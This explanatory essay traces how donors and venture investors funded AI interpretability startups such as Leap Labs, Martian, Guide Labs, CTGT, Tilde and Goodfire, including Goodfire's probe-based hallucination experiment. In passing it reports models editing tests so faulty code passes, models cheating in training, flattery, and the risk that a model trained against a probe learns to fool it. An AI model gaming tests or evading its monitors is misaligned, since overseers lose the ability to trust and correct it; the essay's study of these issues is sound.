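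The Long-Term Future Fund awarded Rumbelow $195,000 in April 2023 to start Leap Labs. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grant record, *Jessica Rumbelow*, describes a plan for commercial applications that would pay for long-term research. Open Philanthropy also gave the company $230,000, mainly on the advice of an outside technical expert, according to its *Leap Labs interpretability research*. Leap was a for-profit company from the start, but the donors provided the combined $425,000 as grants rather than buying shares.

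Leap Labs announced that it was building a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would supply a model, ideally with its training data, and get back a readable account of what the model had learned. The methods were model-agnostic and made as few assumptions as possible about how the model worked inside. In this respect they were closer to LIME than to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Leap's aims were mostly about safety: to find failures in powerful models, create jobs for alignment researchers and make sure that future audits relied on good interpretability. It expected governments and companies to start auditing powerful models, at least for bias.

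When readers asked how it would earn money, Leap Labs said it would probably sell access to the engine over the internet. Leap had also called scientific discovery an important side quest. One reader couldn't see what this had to do with safety and wondered if it was "possible safety washing". Leap answered that it had narrow scientific models in mind, and the reader agreed that these were not worrying in themselves.

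Leap then made this side project its business. In its entry for a startup competition at The AI Conference, Leap offers to help research teams find patterns in their data and doesn't mention AI safety. It lists two new discoveries and eleven collaborations, and says it is in talks about a first industrial pilot. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* reports a $3 million investment led by the venture firm Speedinvest. It dates the investment to 1 January 2023, which is probably a placeholder, since Rumbelow was still getting money to start the organisation that April.

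Leap is the clearest case of donors funding a company that venture investors later backed. Without the grants, it might not have survived long enough to find those investors. Rumbelow was already looking for investors in 2023, but around that time Y Combinator and a venture firm told another interpretability founder that it was too early. However, the donors had paid for research meant to make AI safer, while Speedinvest probably invested in a tool for analysing scientific data.

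Some people in AI safety thought the field needed many more companies anyway. In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), staff at the consultancy AE Studio made much the same case for startups as Ho had, and promised a competition with $50,000 in seed funding. Like Hobbhahn, they worried about customers' influence, and they hoped to build a group of investors with longer horizons. One of them commented that there were only a few early AI safety investors. If so, few founders could count on mission-motivated investors, and the rest needed a product that ordinary investors would fund.

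### Martian sells savings

In November 2023, six months before Anthropic's big result, Martian raised $9 million from the venture firms NEA, Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst. The announcement, Prosus' *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4 by Using Breakthrough “Model Mapping”* (2023), calls Martian's product the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability. A later report, FinSMEs' *Martian Raises $9M in Funding*, gives the same sum, so it probably describes the same round, though it also lists Accenture Ventures as an investor.

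The product was a router, which sends each request to whichever language model should handle it best or most cheaply. Martian said GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a company using GPT-4 for everything sent 80% of its requests to the cheaper model instead, and all requests were the same size, its bill would fall to about 23% of the original (0.2 + 0.8/30).

Martian said it did this by converting models into simpler forms, such as programs that people can read. If it had done that for whole commercial language models, it would have been far ahead of Anthropic, which had only just found readable features in a one-layer model. A router doesn't need such an advance, because it can learn from past results which models do well on which requests. The savings therefore aren't evidence that Martian understood models in depth, though its founders may have sincerely hoped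 to.

The investors hardly mentioned interpretability. NEA's partner talked about AI that was unwieldy and too expensive, and the investor at Prosus said that choosing between models was a growing problem for developers. The Information also described the company as helping customers avoid paying for more expensive models than they need.

The founders, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, had researched language models at the University of Pennsylvania and sold earlier companies. Nothing in this history suggests that safety donors were involved. Anthropic's October 2023 paper came out six weeks before the announcement, so it probably didn't affect the deal either. Martian is therefore the closest example of what investors funded for purely commercial reasons in 2023. They funded a product that saved money, and interpretability was at most the technology behind it.

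### Guide Labs builds models that explain themselves

Guide Labs also attracted investors before May 2024. It joined Y Combinator's Winter 2024 programme and launched there in March. Guide Labs (2024) told potential customers that experts in medicine, lending and drug discovery need to know why a model gave an answer. Explainable AI companies had been serving these kinds of customers for years.

On 17 November 2024, Guide Labs announced a seed round of $9.3 million led by Initialized Capital. It mentioned that businesses were using AI more and that governments wanted to regulate it. It also complained that when a language model gives a wrong answer, users can change the prompt but don't know which part to change. Lightspeed had made nearly the same business case for Goodfire three months earlier.

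Its technical approach is quite different. Guide Labs changes the design, data and training of a model so that the model has to work with concepts people understand. In a simple version of this idea, the model first estimates the strength $c_i$ of each named concept and then adds them up with weights $w_i$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Suppose a lending model gives an applicant 0.9 for stable income, with a weight of 2, and 0.5 for missed payments, with a weight of −3. The score is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. The lender can report stable income and missed payments as the actual reasons for the score, because the model computed it from them. A surrogate such as LIME can only produce reasons that fit the result. The 0.9 and 0.5 could still come from a network that nobody understands, so only the last step is transparent.

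DARPA listed interpretable models as one of its strategies in 2016, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use them instead of opaque ones. Adebayo (2024, revised 2026) wrote in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse-engineering finished models had produced plausible explanations but no systems that people could reliably steer. Guide Labs' investors therefore can't have been betting on sparse autoencoders, although excitement about them may have made any interpretability company easier to fund.

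Adebayo did have support from a safety donor. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists him among eight doctoral students chosen from more than 175 applicants. Its description of him matches the founder, who finished his doctorate at MIT in 2022, according to MIT News. Open Philanthropy set aside about $2.3 million for the eight students over five years, or about $290,000 each if divided equally.

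The fellowship probably made his doctorate easier, but it didn't introduce him to the subject, since he had already studied bias and interpretability for his master's degrees and had published the work on saliency maps the year before. An MIT student with that record would very likely have found other funding. The fellowship also gave its students wide freedom. Aidan Gomez, from the same class, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Guide Labs has mixed origins, but its academic and commercial roots matter more than the fellowship.

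### Startups that followed the lab results

CTGT provides the best direct evidence that the labs' results prompted an investment. In February 2025, it announced a $7.2 million seed round led by Gradient, an early-stage fund that Google started. General Catalyst, Y Combinator and the AI researcher François Chollet also invested.

Gradient's *Our Investment in CTGT* (2025) is unusually specific about the research. It begins with a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, which tracked whether a product review was positive or negative and could be adjusted to change the tone of new text. It then explains superposition, Anthropic's 2023 work on features, and how Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up the method within a year. It cites Golden Gate Claude as an example of what activating a feature can do. Gradient wrote that the potential for business software was clear, because some features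 might relate to unsafe behaviour that a company could reduce by adjusting them.

Gradient also had commercial reasons like those behind the older market for explainable AI. It cited surveys in which 91% of businesses didn't feel very prepared to adopt these models responsibly and 63% of executives named computing costs as a top concern. It hoped interpretability would help with both. Its account fits the idea that customers created the demand and the labs made a new solution believable. But Gradient wrote it after deciding to invest, and recounting famous research makes a small startup look more important.

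But the order of events supports Gradient's account. Gradient met CTGT's founders, Cyril Gorlla and Trevor Tuttle, at a conference in 2024, when the company was new, and most of the lab results Gradient cites were public by then. Earlier work on interpretability had inspired the founders' research at the University of California, San Diego. Donors had funded a little of that earlier work, but there is no sign that they funded CTGT.

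Tilde, founded in 2024, used the labs' method more directly. Tilde released Sieve, a set of tools for controlling models with SAEs, in December 2024, a week before Goodfire released Ember. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* lists an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, with Bain Capital Ventures and some researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic among the other investors. The researchers may have invested to help the field as well as to make money.

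Tilde Research called interpretability "the most important problem in the world", according to Built In's *Tilde*. The company promised gains in speed and performance as well as safety in its job advertisement, *ML Researcher*. It has since released software that runs one type of large model up to 70% faster than existing versions, which is useful to anyone who pays for computing, even if they don't care how the model works. Tilde is hard to classify because its founders' earlier funding is unclear, but its main investors were ordinary venture firms.

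Wisent, founded in 2025, raised between £250,000 and £500,000 from Entrepreneur First and Transpose. It steers models with small sets of contrasting examples. In 2024, Anthropic had compared its features with a similar method that needs less computation. Wisent's customers can have a working filter in minutes, but they learn less about the model than they might from a full set of features.

### Before and after May 2024

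| Company | Venture money | Date of the round | What it offered | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martian | $9 million | November 2023 | Cheaper use of language models | University research and earlier startups |
| Guide Labs | $9.3 million | Announced November 2024 | Models designed to explain themselves | Mixed: academic research, with one safety fellowship |
| CTGT | $7.2 million | Announced February 2025 | Safer and cheaper models for businesses | University research |
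| Wisent | £250,000 to £500,000 | 2025 | Quick steering of models | Unclear |
| Tilde | $8 million | Probably after May 2024 | Control with SAEs, then faster models | Unclear |
| Leap Labs | $3 million | Unclear | Interpretability for any model, then scientific discovery | Grant-funded safety research |

Of these six rounds, only Martian's definitely came before May 2024. Guide Labs, CTGT and Wisent announced or raised theirs later, Tilde probably did too, and Leap's date is unknown. Adding Conjecture's 2022 funding to the earlier group and Goodfire's first two rounds to the later one gives two rounds before May 2024 and five or six after, not counting Leap's.

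The difference is too large to ignore, but so many investors were looking for AI companies by late 2024 that some would probably have funded interpretability anyway. Guide Labs also weakens the case for the May paper as the cause, because Y Combinator admitted the company before the paper came out, perhaps within a year of rejecting the other founder. Guide Labs' team had published more than two dozen papers, so the founders' quality may have mattered as much as the state of the science.

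The older companies are better evidence of commercial motives. Fiddler alone raised more than these six startups combined, and businesses had wanted explanations since well before 2024. But that demand led almost nobody to fund research into how networks work internally. Investors began funding it after companies' own labs had shown they could find and change features in a large model, and once customers had a new kind of model that the old explanations didn't suit.

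Grants played a small part in this. Donors gave Leap $425,000, about 1% of what the six companies raised from investors. Without the grants to Leap and Adebayo, Leap might have failed, but Martian and CTGT would almost certainly have raised the same amount, and Guide Labs probably would have too.

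## Goodfire's $150 million round and the turn to science and model training, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million, three times as much as in its previous round. Its new investors mostly cited Goodfire's own results rather than Anthropic's. Goodfire was also relying less on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the method that had first made the field look worth investing in. So the results that prompted the early investments were probably not the reason investment kept growing.

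B Capital, which had joined the 2025 round, led this one. The full press release, Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), lists DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, who had also invested in Anthropic's first round, as new investors. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons and Wing invested again, as did Juniper Ventures, one of the mission-motivated firms from the seed round. If the valuations include the money raised, Goodfire sold 12% of its equity for $150 million, less than a year after selling 25% for $50 million.

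Anthropic probably didn't take part in the round. Goodfire didn't name it among the investors, and although the list ends with "and others", Anthropic would be an odd name to leave out. Its 2025 investment is enough to explain why The Information still called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" that November.

### From editing models to training them

Goodfire's seed investors had backed a tool for editing finished models. By 2026, the company was also offering to shape models during training, monitor them in use and extract scientific knowledge from them. It had sold access to Ember by the token, but by then it was working closely with a few organisations and looking for customers who wanted custom models. It developed Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own models, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

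Goodfire calls the training part "intentional design". Developers normally choose the data and the goal, and each training step adjusts the model in whatever direction improves its score. They find out what it has learned afterwards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview with Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam, Nathan Labenz discussed an example from Goodfire's blog, in which the training data consist of arithmetic written in pirate speak. A model will learn both the arithmetic and the pirate speak. To separate them, researchers take the change $\mathbf{g}$ that a training step would make to the activations and compare it with the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of each active feature:

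$$a_i = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

If arithmetic is the direction (1, 0), pirate speak is (0, 1) and $\mathbf{g}$ is (3, 4), the step increases arithmetic by 3 and pirate speak by 4. Given these numbers, a language model could label only the arithmetic as desirable.

McGrath said that deleting the pirate part, which leaves (3, 0), works very poorly. The data still reward pirate speak, so the model learns it in a later layer instead. He prefers methods that change what the model is inclined to learn. One of these, inoculation prompting, tells a model during training that it may cheat. A model that then cheats is following its instructions, so it doesn't learn to ignore them.

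McGrath also wanted to move beyond SAEs. Models often store a quantity, such as a number, along a curve. An SAE splits that curve into patches, with perhaps one feature for numbers around five. Someone using an SAE to change how a model treats every day of the week might have to adjust Monday first, and Tuesday only once it appeared in the data.

### An experiment on hallucinations

Goodfire's main evidence for its training methods was an experiment on Google's chat model Gemma 3 12B. Like other chatbots, Gemma hallucinates, or presents false statements as facts. Training a model not to do this is expensive because it requires checking each claim.

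Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, paid for that checking once and then trained cheap probes to imitate it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's long answers and looked them up on the web. The researchers used its verdicts to train one probe that finds claims in Gemma's activations and another that estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma decides in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes judge the retractions and corrections, and training rewards Gemma with the product of three scores:

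$$R = L \times S \times p$$

$L$ measures how readable the response is, $S$ measures whether it is on topic, and $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that Gemma has dealt with the error properly. The reward is the product of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, and an unreadable correction gets almost no reward even if it is accurate.

Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better than Gemma itself at picking the best of 256 attempts to deal with an error, and their picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently held information about its mistakes that couldn't be obtained by prompting it.

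With the whole system running and Gemma making 32 attempts at each fix, hallucinations fell by 58%. Of that, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 from inserting the fixes into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. An untrained Gemma with the same alarms and inserted fixes hallucinated roughly 31% less. In its funding announcement, Goodfire credited the result to "interpretability-informed training", but much of the reduction came from monitoring the model as it wrote.

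The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly, so it corrected only about 12% of all its false claims. But it made nearly the same number of claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become vague. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge. Repeated fixes occasionally made an answer degenerate.

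Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected both. The researchers checked many of its judgments by hand to reduce this risk. A more serious safety concern is that a model trained against a probe may learn to fool it. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't change. This seems to have worked, but they accept that it might fail with more training. In his introduction to the interview, Labenz reported that the founders thought such techniques probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

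The experiment used probes, which had also beaten SAEs in Google DeepMind's tests a year earlier. Sam Marks's standard is that a classifier alone isn't interpretability. By that standard, Goodfire's best result in model training barely counted as interpretability, though the distinction wouldn't matter to a customer trying to fix an unreliable chatbot.

### Alzheimer's and the length of DNA fragments

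The other result did use SAEs. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The company used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. The training samples came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

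The classifier did about as well as leading protein-based tests, but Prima Mente didn't know which signals it was using. Goodfire says in a customer story that Prima Mente needed to narrow those signals down before it could test specific biomarkers in experiments and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how its researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and traced which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and the strongest all tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked the disease to methylation.

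They then tried to detect Alzheimer's from fragment length without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. To avoid picking measures that worked by luck, they resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. They tested a simple classifier built from these on 25 people from a separate study, alongside classifiers built from other kinds of information. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

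| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting brain disease in general.

The test covered only 25 people, and the intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length beats methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that length might reflect sample collection rather than the disease. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so the new part was trying it systematically for Alzheimer's.

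Goodfire called this an early proof of concept in its research post. In its funding announcement, it called the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The evidence fits the first description much better. Still, the SAE pointed the researchers to a signal they weren't expecting, which they could then test without the SAE. That is a good use for an imperfect method, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check. Larger trials were under way when Goodfire published the result.

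### What investors said in 2026

In 2024, Lightspeed credited recent results from the major AI labs for its decision to invest, and in 2025 Menlo mostly praised Goodfire's team. In 2026, investors could cite the company's own research. B Capital's Yan-David Erlich had been an executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking how models train. He had watched thousands of teams who could monitor their models but "couldn't truly understand why" they behaved as they did. He hoped Goodfire would let people steer what models learn, make the models safer and extract their knowledge.

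Randy Glein, Kevin Tu and Maxim Sirenko at DFJ Growth had been looking for a company that could solve this problem before they met Eric Ho. They complained about models that invent court cases or edit a test so that faulty code passes. They cited the Alzheimer's work and a project to tune models for financial services. They argued that AI was at the stage biology reached when scientists learned to read DNA and then edit it. They also listed McGrath, Lee Sharkey and Nick Cammarata as reasons to invest, much as Menlo had.

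Neither Erlich nor DFJ Growth mentioned Anthropic's research or SAEs. Both complained about black boxes, as Lightspeed had two years earlier, so the problem investors wanted to solve had hardly changed, but there was new evidence that someone could solve it. Work-Bench, which had backed both earlier rounds, again cited its long acquaintance with Ho first.

The wider market may explain the price better than any of this. The press release called Goodfire one of the new "neolabs", companies that look for new ways to train models instead of mainly making them bigger. The opening of Bloomberg's report on the round, reposted by Ben's Bites, placed Goodfire among a growing number of startups worth billions that were racing to build the best models. Investors who wanted a share in such a company might have paid a high price for a strong research team in almost any branch of AI.

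### Customers and revenue

Goodfire named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but didn't say which of them paid or how much. Arc had worked with Goodfire on Evo 2. Goodfire describes the Mayo Clinic project as research into what models of the genome have learned, which might include new biomarkers. In the announcement, Goodfire didn't explain what Microsoft was using it for. Contrary Research also reports an August 2025 partnership between Goodfire and Radical AI, which researches new materials.

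Goodfire doesn't appear to have published revenue figures. Even at a generous 50 times annual sales, a $1.25 billion valuation would require sales of $25 million a year. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz mentioned a couple of fairly significant projects for big companies but said Goodfire needed a lot more revenue to support its valuation. He owned a small stake in Goodfire, so he had no obvious reason to play down its sales. Balsam responded by discussing how much research to publish and gave no figures.

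So investors were probably still putting their money in mainly because of what Goodfire's researchers had found and might find next, rather than because of paying customers. Prima Mente's problem was a real one, though, and a customer like that makes future sales easier to imagine. By May 2026, Goodfire had passed the kind of data security audit that large businesses often require from suppliers, so it was at least preparing to sell to more of them.

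Other startups had seen a market in science. Leap Labs had moved into it, and Reticular, founded in 2024, used SAEs to interpret models of proteins. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* advertises predictions about which genetic variants cause disease, with a free database covering 4.2 million variants.

The move into science resembles the drift that Marius Hobbhahn warned Ho about in 2023, since finding biomarkers does little to prevent an AI catastrophe. Goodfire answered that working on real models shows which methods succeed, and that the same methods will help with alignment. The hallucination experiment supports this a little, because its method could in principle also train a model to flatter users less, which the researchers want to try. Nobody has shown that anything learned from the Alzheimer's project will help make chatbots safer.

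### Why the money outlasted the method

Investors kept funding Goodfire despite doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Goodfire announced a $50 million round in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority. It announced a $150 million round in February 2026, two months after the same team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Investors may have agreed to each deal before they heard the latest criticism, but the method's limits were already public by the second deal.

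This suggests that investors in the earlier rounds were betting on a problem and a group of researchers more than on SAEs. The labs' results still mattered in 2024 because they helped Goodfire get funded. Once it had money, Goodfire could hire well-known researchers and produce results with whatever method worked, even if SAEs fell short of their promise.

OpenAI's interest in 2026 probably had more to do with its security breaches that summer. The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the February valuation. Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026), a Chinese news brief, covered the report on 16 November. OpenAI had its own interpretability researchers, so it evidently thought Goodfire had something they lacked.

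Altman may have been drawn mainly by one person. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, he was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, his former employee. In October, MIT Technology Review covered a 26,000-word post in which Cammarata argued that neural networks may be easier to understand than people think. The post drew praise and scepticism from AI researchers, according to Newsroom America.

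OpenAI only explored buying Goodfire, and the companies had also discussed a partnership, so $5 billion is a much weaker guide to Goodfire's value than the price investors paid in February. The deal would have been awkward for Anthropic, which would have received perhaps $20 million from its main rival if it had invested $1 million in 2025 and kept its shares.
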